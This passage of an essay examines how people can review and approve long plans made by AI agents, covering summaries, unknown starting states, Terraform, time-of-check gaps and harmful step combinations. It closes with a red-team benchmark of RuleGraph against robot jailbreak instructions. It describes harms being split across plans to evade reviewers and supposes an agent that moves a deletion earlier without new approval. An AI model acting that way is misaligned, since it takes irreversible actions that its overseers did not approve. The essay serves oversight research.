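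Many long plans cannot be shortened like this. Bäckström and Jonsson show this with a version of the binary counter that offers two ways to do every step. With twenty switches, there are 1,048,575 choices and so 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵ different plans. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them can be described in 1,000 bits (ones and zeros) or fewer. Nearly all the plans take about as many bits to describe as they have steps.

When a problem has a few tidy plans, such as the one that always uses the first version of a step, a reviewer could insist on one of them. Some problems probably have none. Bäckström and Jonsson construct problems whose plans must work through every logic puzzle of a given size and show, at a known position, whether each has a solution. A short form of such a plan that allowed quick look-up would be a compact answer key to all those puzzles, and complexity theorists strongly doubt that such keys exist.

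Even when a plan has a short form, the reviewer needs to know that the form produces a correct plan. Bäckström and Jonsson show that checking this may be as hard as solving the original planning problem, unless the form is correct by design. The Hanoi method comes with a proof, but a compressed list from an unfamiliar planner may not.

If a plan applies the same rule to ten thousand customer files, a reviewer can read the rule once and then check the list of files for odd entries. A schedule for building a factory is harder to review because it may contain thousands of tasks that differ in ways that matter.

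### Approving parts by what they promise

A planner can divide a thousand steps into twenty parts of fifty and state what each part needs and what it will achieve. For example, the stated result of one part might be that the new server holds every customer record and the old server is unchanged. The reviewer can read all twenty statements in ten minutes and check that each part leaves in place what the next one needs, as the postcondition of one Hoare triple must satisfy the precondition of the next.

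The approval is then only as reliable as the promises. If people check each part at the rates assumed earlier, the chance that a part of fifty steps has no errors left after review is 0.999⁵⁰, or 95 per cent. The chance that all twenty parts have none is 37 per cent, the same as before. Dividing the plan lets several people share the reading, but it makes the result more reliable only if people review short parts more accurately than long plans.

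The experiment by Baum and colleagues suggests that they are, but a more direct test was less encouraging. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), participants reviewed about 100 lines across seven files, with three planted faults. Participants who received the unrelated changes separately raised fewer false alarms but found no more of the planted faults. A change of 100 lines may be too small for the separation to matter much.

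Hierarchy saves far more work when the parts repeat. Each Hanoi macro has a stated effect, such as moving the twelve smallest discs from one peg to another. Once a reviewer has checked all 54 macros, they don't need to check the million moves separately. Soteria's reusable sub-plans save work in the same way. Without repetition, a million-step plan in which every part contains ten smaller ones has 111,111 stated effects above the level of single steps, and a reviewer has to check them all.

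The promises also have to cover side effects, such as the nightly invoices that would stop with the old server.

### Approving a summary

A summary is quicker to read than a set of promises. Suppose a planner summarises a thousand steps as "move the customer records, set up backups and retire the old equipment", and step 612 erases five years of old backups. The summary is accurate, because the old backups were on the old equipment, but the reviewer who approves it has not considered whether to erase those backups.

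If part of a plan doesn't produce the promised result, a good simulation can reveal the failure, because the simulated state will differ from the promised one. A summary, however, can be entirely true and still omit a fact that would have changed the reviewer's mind. Finding the omission means comparing the summary with the full plan, which takes the eight hours the summary was supposed to save. This may still be worthwhile if one person checks the summary and fifty others rely on it.

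If the planner has to link each sentence of the summary to the steps it describes, a program can check that every step is linked to a sentence. The reviewer can then open the steps behind any sentence that seems vague. Step 612 would at least be listed under "retire the old equipment", where a reviewer who opened those steps might find it.

Bäckström and Jonsson suggest grouping steps that serve the same purpose. One of their long plans alternates between steps that advance a counter and steps that check that some condition is false. Replacing each step with the name of its group would make the pattern obvious, and a single loop could then describe nearly the whole plan. The reader would know that the summary omits which member of the group each step is. That detail can be crucial, since repeating "delete a file" 800 times could be a routine clean-up or a disaster, depending on which files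 are deleted.

Another language model could compare the summary with the plan, but then the reviewer has to trust that model too. (Debate between AI systems, in which one can point out what another has omitted, is a more elaborate version of this idea.) The company in the pull-request study already relies heavily on AI reviewers, and He, Agarwal and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate them.

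### Leaving the length to a program

A plan's length hardly matters for rules that a validator such as VAL or a proof checker can test. In the twenty-disc plan, checking that no disc lands on a smaller one takes about a million comparisons, which an ordinary laptop can do quickly.

Faults that break no stated rule are as hard to find as before. Suppose the rules cover eight faults in ten and the program catches all of those. Two steps in every thousand are still faulty when the reviewer starts reading, and a reviewer who catches nine faults in ten will miss one fault in every five thousand steps. The chance that a thousand-step plan has no faults left after review rises from 37 to 82 per cent, but for a ten-thousand-step plan it is still only 14 per cent. The review takes as long as it did without the program, because the remaining faults could be anywhere.

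A reviewer with less time can have the program pick out the steps that delete something, spend money or give somebody access. If there are 50 of these in a thousand, reading them takes 25 minutes. But, like Soteria's rule against deletion commands, the program will miss anything its author didn't think of, such as a copy command that overwrites an existing file.

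## Steps whose effects depend on unknown conditions

In the plan for the customer records, step 4 deletes the old server, along with any orders that arrived between the copy and the switch to the new server. A reviewer can't tell from the plan's five lines whether any orders will be lost, because that depends on whether customers order during that interval. They are more likely to do so on a busy afternoon than on a quiet night, but the plan's text is the same in both cases.

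If orders arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* an hour, the chance that none arrives in *t* hours is e⁻ʳᵗ. If the shop takes six orders an hour and ten minutes pass between the copy and the switch, the chance of no order is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so the company would lose at least one order in 63 per cent of runs. In a shop that takes one order every ten hours, the plan would lose an order only about once in sixty runs, so five runs without trouble would be very little evidence that the plan is safe.

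### Every state the plan might start in

A more systematic approach is to write down the facts that nobody knows. With *m* unknown yes-or-no facts there are up to 2ᵐ possible starting states, or fewer if some combinations can't occur. Future events can go on the list too, in the form "a customer will order between steps 1 and 2". The server plan has at least two unknown facts:

| Will an order arrive between steps 1 and 2? | Does the invoice program run on the old server? | Result of the five steps |
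|---|---|---|
| No | No | Everything works |
| Yes | No | The company loses an order |
| No | Yes | Invoices stop |
| Yes | Yes | The company loses an order and invoices stop |

The earlier simulation of this plan covered only the top row, which is one possible starting state. Ten unknown true-or-false facts give up to 1,024 starting states, and twenty give up to 1,048,576. An agent could check conditions as it goes and adjust, but a fixed plan takes the same steps from every starting state, so it is safe only if those steps are safe from all of them.

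Planning researchers call a plan that works without any observation a conformant plan. Goldman and Boddy (1996), in *Expressive Planning and Explicit Knowledge*, also call it "fail-safe". They illustrate it with a puzzle by Drew McDermott in which one of two identical packages contains a bomb, and putting the bomb in a toilet makes it harmless. The plan "immerse package 1, immerse package 2" works whichever package holds the bomb. In another version, only one package fits in the toilet, and the planner has a bomb detector. The plan then needs a branch that immerses whichever package the detector shows to contain the bomb.

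Let *B* be the set of possible starting states. A plan is conformant if, for every state *s* in *B*, all its steps can run in order from *s* and the goal is true at the end.

The claim that one plan works in every state is stronger than the claim that each state has some plan that works in it. When only one package fits, the weaker claim is still true because immersing the right package always works, but a plan fixed before anyone knows which package is right can't immerse the right one in every state.

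Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃\*∀\* Hyperproperties*, show that the stronger claim belongs to a wider class of statements that compare several runs of a system. Another such statement is that a program's output never reveals a secret input. Watching a single run can't establish a claim of this kind.

### How hard the checking is

A program can check a plan against all the possible starting states at once by tracking them as a set. For each step, it requires the precondition to be true in every state in the set, then applies the step to each state. At the end, it tests whether the goal is true in every remaining state. This can be difficult because the set may be enormous.

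Brafman and Hoffmann (2004), in *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search*, prove that deciding whether a given fact is certain to hold after a given list of steps is co-NP-complete. One starting state from which the plan fails is enough to refute it, and a single simulation can confirm the failure. But nobody knows a method that can always show quickly that no such state exists, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. Even a one-step plan can be this hard to check. The proof uses a step that makes a fact true if the starting state breaks any rule on a long list. The fact is certain to hold exactly when the rules are impossible to satisfy together, and deciding whether they are is a standard hard problem.

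In practice, this checking often works well. Brafman and Hoffmann's program writes the plan and everything known about the starting state as one logical formula, adds the claim that the goal is false at the end, and gives the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. In their small example, a robot is in one of two places and the plan is to move right. The solver finds no way for the robot to end up anywhere but on the right, so the plan works from both places. If the solver finds a solution, that solution describes a starting state in which the plan fails. A reviewer could then ask the administrator whether that state is really possible. The method did well on a variety of standard test problems, even with a very basic solver.

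A faster check marks every fact as true, false or unknown and goes through the plan once. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) explains that this check never passes a bad plan but rejects some good ones. Suppose the invoice program runs on either the old server or the new one, and a step says "if it is on the old server, move it to the new one". The program ends up on the new server either way. The check can't confirm this, because it marks both locations as unknown and doesn't record that one of them must be true.

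Palacios and Geffner also show when a few starting states can stand in for all the others. If each precondition and each part of the goal depends on only a small number of unknown facts in combination, the number of states to check grows fairly slowly as facts are added. This condition held in most of the standard test problems. Suppose ten facts are unknown and each can be true or false, which gives 1,024 possible starting states. If each precondition and each part of the goal depends on only one of those facts, two simulations are enough, one with all ten facts true and the other with all ten false. If pairs of facts matter, six well-chosen simulations will cover every combination of every pair, but before relying on those six, the reviewer needs a reason to believe that no fault requires three facts to coincide.

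Finding a conformant plan is harder than checking one. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, worked out how much harder:

| Problem, with *n* true-or-false conditions | Known start, one outcome per step | Unknown conditions, no observation |
|---|---|---|
| Does any plan exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Does a reasonably short plan exist? | NP-complete | Solvable in PSPACE |
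| Upper limit on the steps needed | 2ⁿ − 1 | 2^(2ⁿ) |

EXPSPACE problems, unlike PSPACE ones, can need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. "Reasonably short" means no longer than some fixed power of the problem's size. The limit in the last row is so high because a conformant plan moves between sets of states, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) of those. With five conditions, the limit rises from 31 steps to about 4.3 billion, though few real plans will come close to it.

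The difficulty of conformant planning falls mostly on the planner, because the reviewer doesn't have to find the plan. It matters to the reviewer mainly because there may be no conformant plan, in which case every fixed plan will fail from at least one possible starting state. Palacios and Geffner say that few practical problems are purely conformant.

All of these methods also require someone to list the unknown facts first. The 2ᵐ states cover only the facts on that list, so these methods miss an unlisted precondition, just as the simulator did.

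### Terraform's blanks

Terraform, a program made by HashiCorp, manages computer infrastructure through plans that people can approve. A user describes the machines and services they want. Terraform compares this description with what already exists and lists everything it would create, change or delete.

A plan can list every step and still leave some details unknown until the steps run. HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* sets up one virtual machine on Amazon's cloud service, and the plan shows many values only as "known after apply". In the detailed version of the plan, the unknown values include which group of data centres the machine will run in and whether it will have a public internet address. A person who approves the plan therefore doesn't know whether outsiders will be able to reach the machine through a public address.

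Unknown values can also cause programs that check plans against company rules to miss violations. Terraform predicts the state after the plan has run, and Sentinel, HashiCorp's rule-checking system, can read that prediction. According to HashiCorp's *Import*, the reference page for this feature, the predicted state "is not guaranteed to be the final state". It also leaves out unknown values, even for items that had a known value before. If a rule forbids public addresses and an address is still unknown, the check may find nothing in the predicted state and pass the plan.

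Terraform keeps a separate record of which values are unknown, and the same page includes a sample rule that rejects any new machine whose software image is still undecided. This rule applies the same three-valued check, which is safe because it treats "unknown" as a failure, but it will reject some plans that would have been fine.

A plan can also list changes that never happen. HashiCorp describes a run where the plan listed two changes and Terraform made only one. The second change depended on a value that Terraform had to re-read during the run, and the value turned out to be the same as before. Listing possible changes is cautious, but the drawback is probably that readers who often see listed changes that don't happen may stop taking them seriously.

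A user can save a Terraform plan and run it later. Terraform then makes only the changes in that plan, without prompting for approval again. This prevents anyone from running a different set of changes from the one approved.

Terraform also will not run a saved plan that is out of date. According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages and gives each new version of the record a higher serial number. A saved plan contains the serial number of the version it was based on. If the latest version has a different number when somebody tries to run the plan, Terraform stops with an error.

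This test compares one record with another, and the record can differ from the actual machines. HashiCorp attributes unexpected plans to a mismatch between the user's description, the actual infrastructure and Terraform's records. Terraform normally checks the machines while making a plan and reports what has changed, although IBM notes that users can switch this off. But if a colleague resizes a machine by hand after the plan is saved, the record may not change, in which case the serial numbers will still match. The test can also reject a plan that is still good, because an unrelated change to the same record raises the serial number.

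### Between the check and the step

Security engineers call this kind of problem a gap between the time of check and the time of use. A program checks a condition and then acts on it, but the condition changes in between. For example, an administrator correctly confirms at nine o'clock that the new server has enough free space, another team fills the disk at eleven, and the copy fails at noon.

When an agent built on a language model looks something up with one call and acts on the answer with another, the answer can become outdated between the calls. Soteria's airline rule, for example, requires the agent to check for flown flights before a cancellation. The agent still obeys this rule if the passenger boards a plane between the check and the cancellation, because the rule sets the order of the two calls but doesn't limit the time between them.

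The best fix is to combine the check and the action into a single operation that nothing can interrupt. For example, if the airline's database runs "Cancel this reservation if it has no flown flights" as one operation, the passenger can't board between the check and the cancellation. But someone has to build that operation into the database first, and many services offer only separate calls for checking and acting.

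A fixed plan has at least two such gaps. The first is between the last time the planner or reviewer looked at the world and the start of step 1. The others occur during the run, between one step and a later step that relies on it. The customer orders fall into a gap of the second kind. Rechecking everything just before step 1 would not save them, because they don't exist yet.

Some conditions are hard to check at any time. In spring 2009, the wheels of NASA's Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust that looked like ordinary ground and sank into soft sand underneath. Like Perseverance's drivers today, Spirit's drivers relied largely on pictures of the surface, which did not show the sand below. Engineers spent months using test vehicles on Earth to work out how to free the rover, but they never succeeded. In January 2010, NASA announced that Spirit would become a stationary research platform.

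Reading the drive commands more carefully would probably not have helped, because the fault was not in the commands. A simulation based on the same pictures would probably not have helped either.

### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to find out more before planning. Each fact established can halve the number of possible starting states, so ten facts could reduce 1,024 states to one. The administrator can find out about the invoices by listing the programs on the old server, which takes a few minutes. *Conformant Graphplan* (Smith and Weld, 1998) recommends observing when it takes little effort to observe but acting would use a lot of resources or be dangerous. However, an observation can go out of date before the plan runs, and nobody can observe an order that a customer hasn't placed yet.

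Another option is to choose steps that work in every possible state. Smith and Weld point out that a surgical instrument may be hard to check for sterility but easy to sterilise. Goldman and Boddy describe a robot whose position is unknown. It can move towards an obstacle far enough to reach it from any possible starting point, and its position is then known. Both steps remove the uncertainty without a measurement.

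For the server plan, the equivalent is to close the shop before step 1 and reopen it after step 2, so no order can arrive in between. At six orders an hour, this turns away about one customer on average, the same as the number of orders the original plan would lose. But a customer who sees a "closed for ten minutes" sign can come back, whereas one whose order has disappeared may already have paid.

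A step added to deal with one possible state can cause trouble in another, because the executor carries out every step whatever the state. Smith and Weld show this by changing the bomb puzzle so that each immersion clogs the toilet. Immersing the first package is right if it holds the bomb, but if it doesn't, the clogged toilet can't take the second package. Similarly, they point out that when a patient has one of several possible diseases, a treatment that covers them all must also avoid bad interactions between the drugs.

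In the server plan, a planner might try to recover late orders by copying the whole database again after the switch. This works only if nobody has used the new site yet, because the second copy overwrites the new server's database and erases any orders placed there.

A plan can also include stop conditions, such as "before step 4, compare the newest order on each server, and stop if they differ". These add branches, but they are easy to review because each one just ends the plan. A twenty-step plan with a possible stop before each step can run in only 21 ways, stopping at one of twenty points or continuing to the end. The reviewer has to check whether it would be safe to leave things as they are at each point. Stopping before step 4, for example, leaves the company with two servers and a working website. There are far fewer safe stopping points in surgery or on a flight.

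Haslum and Jonsson show that a plan that looks like a plain list can still contain limited branching if the effect of a single step depends on the state. For example, "Delete the old server if the copies match" is one line with two possible outcomes. A reviewer counting branches should include these outcomes.

A stop condition also has to detect the problem before the damage occurs. A rover can compare how far its wheels have turned with how far it has moved, and stop when the two differ. This limits how deep it digs, but by then it may already have broken through the crust.

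An approval can expire after a set time, such as one hour, or when some record changes, as in Terraform. Expiry protects against changes that happen before step 1, but not against orders that arrive during the run. It also creates extra work, especially when many people change the same record. Suppose a team updates its record at random, once every four hours on average. By the formula used for the orders, a plan that waits one hour for approval has a 78 per cent chance of still being valid, but one that waits eight hours has only a 14 per cent chance. Reviewers who have to keep approving the same plan will be tempted to stop reading it, so an expiry rule that is too strict may do more harm than good.

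### Approving one segment at a time

People can also divide the plan into segments and check the results of each before approving the next. The best places to divide it are just before steps that can't be undone. In the server plan, the reviewer could approve steps 1 to 3, inspect the new server, find any missing orders, and only then decide about the deletion. This would require one extra decision and would probably catch both faults in the table.

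The reviewer gives up the view of the whole plan, however, if the planner writes each segment only after seeing how the previous one went. Take a twenty-step job and suppose that each segment ends with one of two possible observations. With segments of *L* steps, the number of different segments that the planner might have to write is 2^(20/*L*) − 1:

| Steps per segment | Approvals in one run | Different segments that might be needed |
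|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

The last row has the same number of cases as an agent that chooses each of twenty actions after seeing the result of the previous one. The numbers match because a planner that checks the current state, proposes one step, waits for approval and then checks again is such an agent, and the reviewer is supervising it step by step. The reviewer can still veto any step, with fresh information each time, but can no longer read the future actions in advance, which was the reason for asking for a fixed plan.

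Shorter segments don't make it easier to choose well, either. The lecture slides *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning* point out that picking only the next action is generally no simpler than producing a complete plan, because an action is a good first step only if the job can still be finished afterward. The same applies to the person who approves a segment. Steps 1 and 2 might be harmless in themselves but leave the company with half its customers on each server and no safe way to bring them together. It is therefore sensible to ask for a provisional version of the remaining steps with every segment, even though they may change.

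### Plans that change while they run

Some current systems ask for a complete plan at the start and then let the agent rewrite it. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives users planning instructions for its coding agent, Codex, to follow on long programming jobs. OpenAI says that a very similar document enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. It also says that users can read a plan to verify the approach before the long work begins.

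OpenAI's instructions call these plans "living documents" that the agent must revise as it makes progress and discoveries. The agent is supposed to resolve ambiguities by itself and, when it finishes one stage, "simply proceed to the next milestone" without asking the user what to do. OpenAI says it chose the wording partly to make the model implement precisely what the plan specifies. But an approval given at the start covers only the first version of the plan, and by the sixth hour of work the plan may specify something that no person has read.

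This is a reasonable way to write software, because programmers rarely know at the start everything a large change will involve, and a plan that could not be revised along the way would often fail. The instructions also limit the damage from mistakes by telling the agent to save its work often, write steps that are safe to repeat, try out uncertain ideas in prototypes, and provide a backup or fallback before doing anything destructive. The agent must record each decision and the reason for it, so a person can later reconstruct how the plan changed.

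The same instructions would be riskier for the customer records. Suppose the agent discovers on Thursday that the old server's lease ends the next day. It moves the deletion to an earlier time, clearly explains why in the decision log, and continues. The administrator can read the explanation on Monday, but by then it is too late to stop the deletion.

To keep the approval meaningful, a company could compare every revision with the last approved version. The agent could make small changes freely, but any revision that adds a deletion, a payment or a new permission would need a new approval. OpenAI's milestones would be natural places for this check, since the instructions already require people to be able to verify each one independently. The seven-hour run would then sometimes have to wait until someone was available to review the changes.

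## Harmless steps that do harm together

The customer-records plan has another fault, which doesn't depend on any unknown condition. Step 3 writes nightly backups of the customer database to folder F, and step 5 gives an outside auditor read access to the same folder. Both steps are routine, so a reviewer who considered either one alone would have little reason to object. Together, the steps let the auditor read every customer's records, which isn't necessary for checking the accounts.

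This plan passed the simulation. The final state showed that backups go to F and that the auditor can read F, but both facts were part of the goal, so they counted in the plan's favour. No rule covered who could read customer records. Once somebody notices the fault, it is easy to fix by putting the audit documents in a separate folder and sharing only that one.

A plan can fail a test that each of its steps passes. Safety engineers make the same point about machines. Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents at MIT, told *Control*, an industry magazine, that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed", because of how components interact. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she treats safety as a property of the whole system and argues that engineers must control it at that level. The approach began with the aerospace engineers who built American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s,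 according to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*.

### Interaction, accumulation and division

The backups and the auditor's access are an example of interaction, in which one step creates the condition that makes another harmful. Other steps can determine whether the harm occurs. If the plan withdrew the auditor's access before the first backup ran, it would still contain both steps but disclose nothing.

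Harm can also accumulate across steps. Suppose a company requires special approval only for payments above 1,000 pounds, and a project has a budget of 10,000 pounds. In a plan with twelve payments of 900 pounds, each payment is under the limit, but the total is 800 pounds over budget.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch on his own victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer now makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

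A reviewer who read one torturer's original plan would see a thousand turns on one victim and could add them up. After the change, each plan consists of one press of a button, and a reviewer can't tell from any single plan that anyone will be in severe pain. This division across plans also happens in ordinary offices. Suppose the head of operations approves a plan on Monday to write backups to F, and the head of finance approves a plan on Tuesday to share F with the auditor. Each has read every line of the plan they approved, but nobody has read both plans, which together give the auditor access to the backups. People can also divide a harmful task on purpose, so that each part looks harmless to whoever approves it.

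Parfit calls it a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. He holds that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Philosophers have argued about this since, and *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses an exchange between Frank Jackson and Ben Eggleston. Someone who reviews a whole plan can mostly ignore the dispute, because approving the plan is a single act whose effects include everything the steps do together. The dispute does matter for the heads of operations and finance, since each approved something that would have been harmless without the other's decision.

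Parfit's other cases show that effects can each stay within a limit and still add up to a large total. If a commuter drives instead of taking the bus and delays a thousand people by two seconds each, nobody notices, but the total delay is about 33 minutes. Very small risks also add up. Parfit imagines reactor components that each have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With many reactors and many such components, the world soon runs this risk a million times. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 63 per cent. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same question about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which exposed many people to effects that were supposedly too slight to perceive.

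### Comparing steps or checking states

A reviewer could look for interactions by comparing every step with every other step. A plan of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 groups of three, so this soon becomes impractical:

| Steps | Pairs | Groups of three | Checks of one rule on the state after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 20 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 100 |
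| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each pair of steps needs 95 minutes for a twenty-step plan. For a thousand-step plan, checking every pair would take 173 days without a break, and checking every group of three at the same rate would take about 158 years. Larger groups can cause harm too, and even twenty steps form 1,048,555 groups of two or more.

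The last column of the table shows a much cheaper method. The reviewer states an invariant, a condition that must hold after every step, and a program tests it on each state that the simulation produces. For the server plan, a suitable invariant is "no outsider can read customer records":

| After step | New facts in the state | Does the invariant hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new server also holds the database | Yes |
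| 2 | The website reads from the new server | Yes |
| 3 | Folder F receives copies of the customer records | Yes |
| 4 | The old server no longer exists | Yes |
| 5 | The auditor can read folder F | No |

When the program reaches step 5, the state already includes the effect of step 3, so the program finds the fault without comparing the two steps. The same test would catch a harm that needed seven steps, provided the state included all their effects.

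The state also reflects steps that prevent the harm. If another step encrypts the backups with a key that the auditor doesn't have, sharing the folder no longer discloses the records. A reviewer who compared only steps 3 and 5 would raise a false alarm.

The method depends on what the state records. The table in the earlier simulation listed only that "nightly backups go to F". To find the fault, the program also needs a rule that a backup of a database contains whatever the database contains. Someone has to write that rule, just as someone had to write the rule that a program stops when its machine disappears.

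The program also has to test every state, because the evidence of a harm may be gone by the end. If the plan withdrew the auditor's access after a week, the final state would satisfy the invariant, but the auditor would have had a week to copy the files. Some harms begin and end within a single step. A robot told to "go to the kitchen" may pass through a room it should avoid, although it starts and finishes in acceptable places. *GARV* (2026) describes a program that expands each high-level robot action into a trace of smaller events and checks the trace against a safety monitor. In tests with fixed routes, the expansion exposed all 12 hidden hazards, and the program also judged the safe and the openly unsafe control plans correctly. As with any proof about a plan, the resulting certificate holds only in the model.

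An invariant applies to the state as a whole, which fits Leveson's view of safety. *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on her book, explains that technical failures rarely come from a single component and usually involve several incidents and unintended interactions. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), engineers usually can't predict every way an accident might happen in a complex system, but a thorough analysis of its hazards can rule out whole classes of accidents. The rule about customer records similarly covers every combination of steps that would let an outsider read them, including those no reviewer has imagined.

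The same method can handle accumulation if the state includes a running total. For the project with the 10,000-pound budget, the program would add each payment to the total and reject the plan at the twelfth payment, when the total exceeds the budget.

A person or program that approves actions one at a time could apply these rules too, if it kept an up-to-date record of the state. But it would discover the overspending only after the company had made eleven payments. If the project is worthless without the twelfth, the company would have wasted 9,900 pounds. A reviewer with the whole plan learns of the problem before the first payment and can still look for cheaper suppliers. An approver who keeps no record would miss the problem.

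Catching harm that is divided across plans requires a record that the plans share. If the company's record of the future state includes the effects of every approved plan, the finance department's request will fail the check, because the record already shows that F will receive customer records. This is easiest when one plan has to finish before the next begins. The steps of two twenty-step plans that run at the same time can interleave in about 138 billion ways. A program can often avoid considering them all by checking whether the plans use any of the same folders, accounts or machines. If they don't, the order rarely matters, though a shared budget or secret can still connect the plans.

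### Secrets that build up

Database designers use the term "aggregation problem" for cases where a collection of data needs more protection than any item in it. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues survey the problem for the US National Computer Security Center in *NCSC Technical Report*. In one version, the harm comes from linking different kinds of facts. An employee's name and a list of salaries may both be public, but the link between a name and a salary is sensitive. In the other version, the harm comes from quantity. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is secret.

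Designers can control links fairly well by labelling the link itself as secret. Quantity is harder. Marks, Motro and Jajodia, in *Enhancing the Controlled Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, propose a counter for each group of entries that needs protection. Let *T* be the largest number of entries from the group that one person may see, *D* the number that person has already seen, and *M* the number of new ones that an answer would reveal. The database refuses to answer if

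*D* + *M* > *T*.

The counter *D* carries over from one request to the next, as the running total did for the payments. An entry the person has already seen doesn't count again.

A simple counter can miss combinations of answers. In an example from Marks and colleagues, which uses a small telephone book, suppose the protected group is the people who work in room 307 of building 1. One list gives everyone in building 1, and another gives everyone in any room numbered 307. Neither list identifies the group by itself, but anyone with both can find the two people who appear on each, Jones and Helmick. Marks and colleagues solve this by counting any answer that includes the names of people in the group, even if it leaves out the room or the building. However, each person who asks has a separate counter, so the counters don't track what two people could learn by combining their answers.

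Setting the limit *T* is harder than enforcing it. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency is trying to hide with its secret telephone book. It could be the total number of staff, the size of a particular department, or the names of a few special employees, and each would need a different rule. They describe a similar difficulty with a list of army units: hardly anyone can say how many units it can include before it reveals the army's fighting strength, and a list of communications units alone might reveal it indirectly. Some researchers consider such limits fundamentally unsound, but organisations use them as a compromise because treating every telephone number as secret would make daily work impractical.

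The same problem limits invariants for plans. A program can quickly test "no outsider can read customer records", but it can't test "no outsider should learn too much about the company" until somebody defines "too much". Checking an invariant catches unforeseen combinations of steps, but only if they lead to a harm that somebody has stated.

It also can't find a harm if the state lacks the relevant facts. *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a language model to predict whether a robot's action is risky, based on a list of objects and the recorded relations between them. The model is told to answer "safe" unless a chain of recorded relations connects the objects in the action to a hazard, and not to use common sense beyond the list. In one example, a lamp, a notebook and a plastic bag are on the same desk, and the correct answer is "safe" because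 nothing in the record puts the bag near the lamp. This rule presumably prevents many false alarms, but the check will miss the danger if the bag is in fact touching a hot lamp.

### Removing the harmful part

When a check finds a harmful combination, somebody has to decide what to change. Removing either step 3 or step 5 from the server plan would prevent the disclosure. But if the plan gave the auditor access to F through both a personal account and a group membership, removing only one would leave the auditor with access. A reviewer who considered removing each one separately would therefore conclude that neither matters.

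Parfit discusses the same puzzle with two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. He says that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group that could have prevented it by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen but not a bystander. Similarly, a reviewer of the server plan would remove the smallest set of steps that prevents the disclosure, for instance both ways of sharing F, or the single step that writes backups to F. When several sets would work, the reviewer has to choose based on which steps the company most needs.

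Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, automate this kind of repair. Their system, RuleGraph, is for robots that receive an instruction in ordinary language, which may mix harmless requests with harmful ones. It uses language models to produce a complete list of actions before the robot moves:

1. Divide the instruction into its basic parts and judge each part in the context of the whole instruction.
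2. Set aside the parts that are harmful in themselves, then look for parts among the rest that become harmful in combination.
3. Remove the smallest set of parts that breaks the combination, or all of them if the model can't identify such a set.
4. Write a safe goal from the remaining parts and judge the state of the world that it implies. If that state would still be harmful, refuse the request.
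5. Make a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, then merge the plans in pairs until one plan satisfies every rule.

Step 4 can catch a bad result that was missed when the parts were judged separately. In step 5, RuleGraph writes a new plan at each merge, because joining two plans that each obey their own rule may produce one that breaks both. Its rules also tend to describe combinations. For example, "never touch a person while holding a knife" allows either action alone.

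Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with a planner that had no safeguards, a planner paired with a language model that judges its plans and sends them back for revision, and two existing safety systems, RoboGuard and SafePlan. All used GPT-4o. One set of 70 instructions contained only attacks, which the robot should refuse outright. The researchers wrote another set of 97 themselves, and most combined legitimate requests with one harmful request. To handle a mixed instruction correctly, a system had to complete every legitimate part and no harmful part.

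| System | Attacks that succeeded, attack-only set | Handled correctly, attack-only set | Attacks that succeeded, mostly mixed set | Handled correctly, mostly mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| One plan with a judge | 4.3% | 87.1% | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

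RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in a separate, harmless set, so it didn't stop attacks simply by refusing everything. When an attacker could see each system's internal decisions and try again, RoboGuard's failures on the attack-only set rose from four to seven and SafePlan's from two to six, while RuleGraph still had none.

The large gap on the mixed instructions is partly due to the scoring. The other systems accept or reject an instruction as a whole, so they could hardly do well on a test that requires partial completion. The number of successful attacks is a fairer comparison, but it rests on few cases. SafePlan let through five of the 97 attacks and RuleGraph let through none, though RuleGraph's true failure rate on such instructions could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

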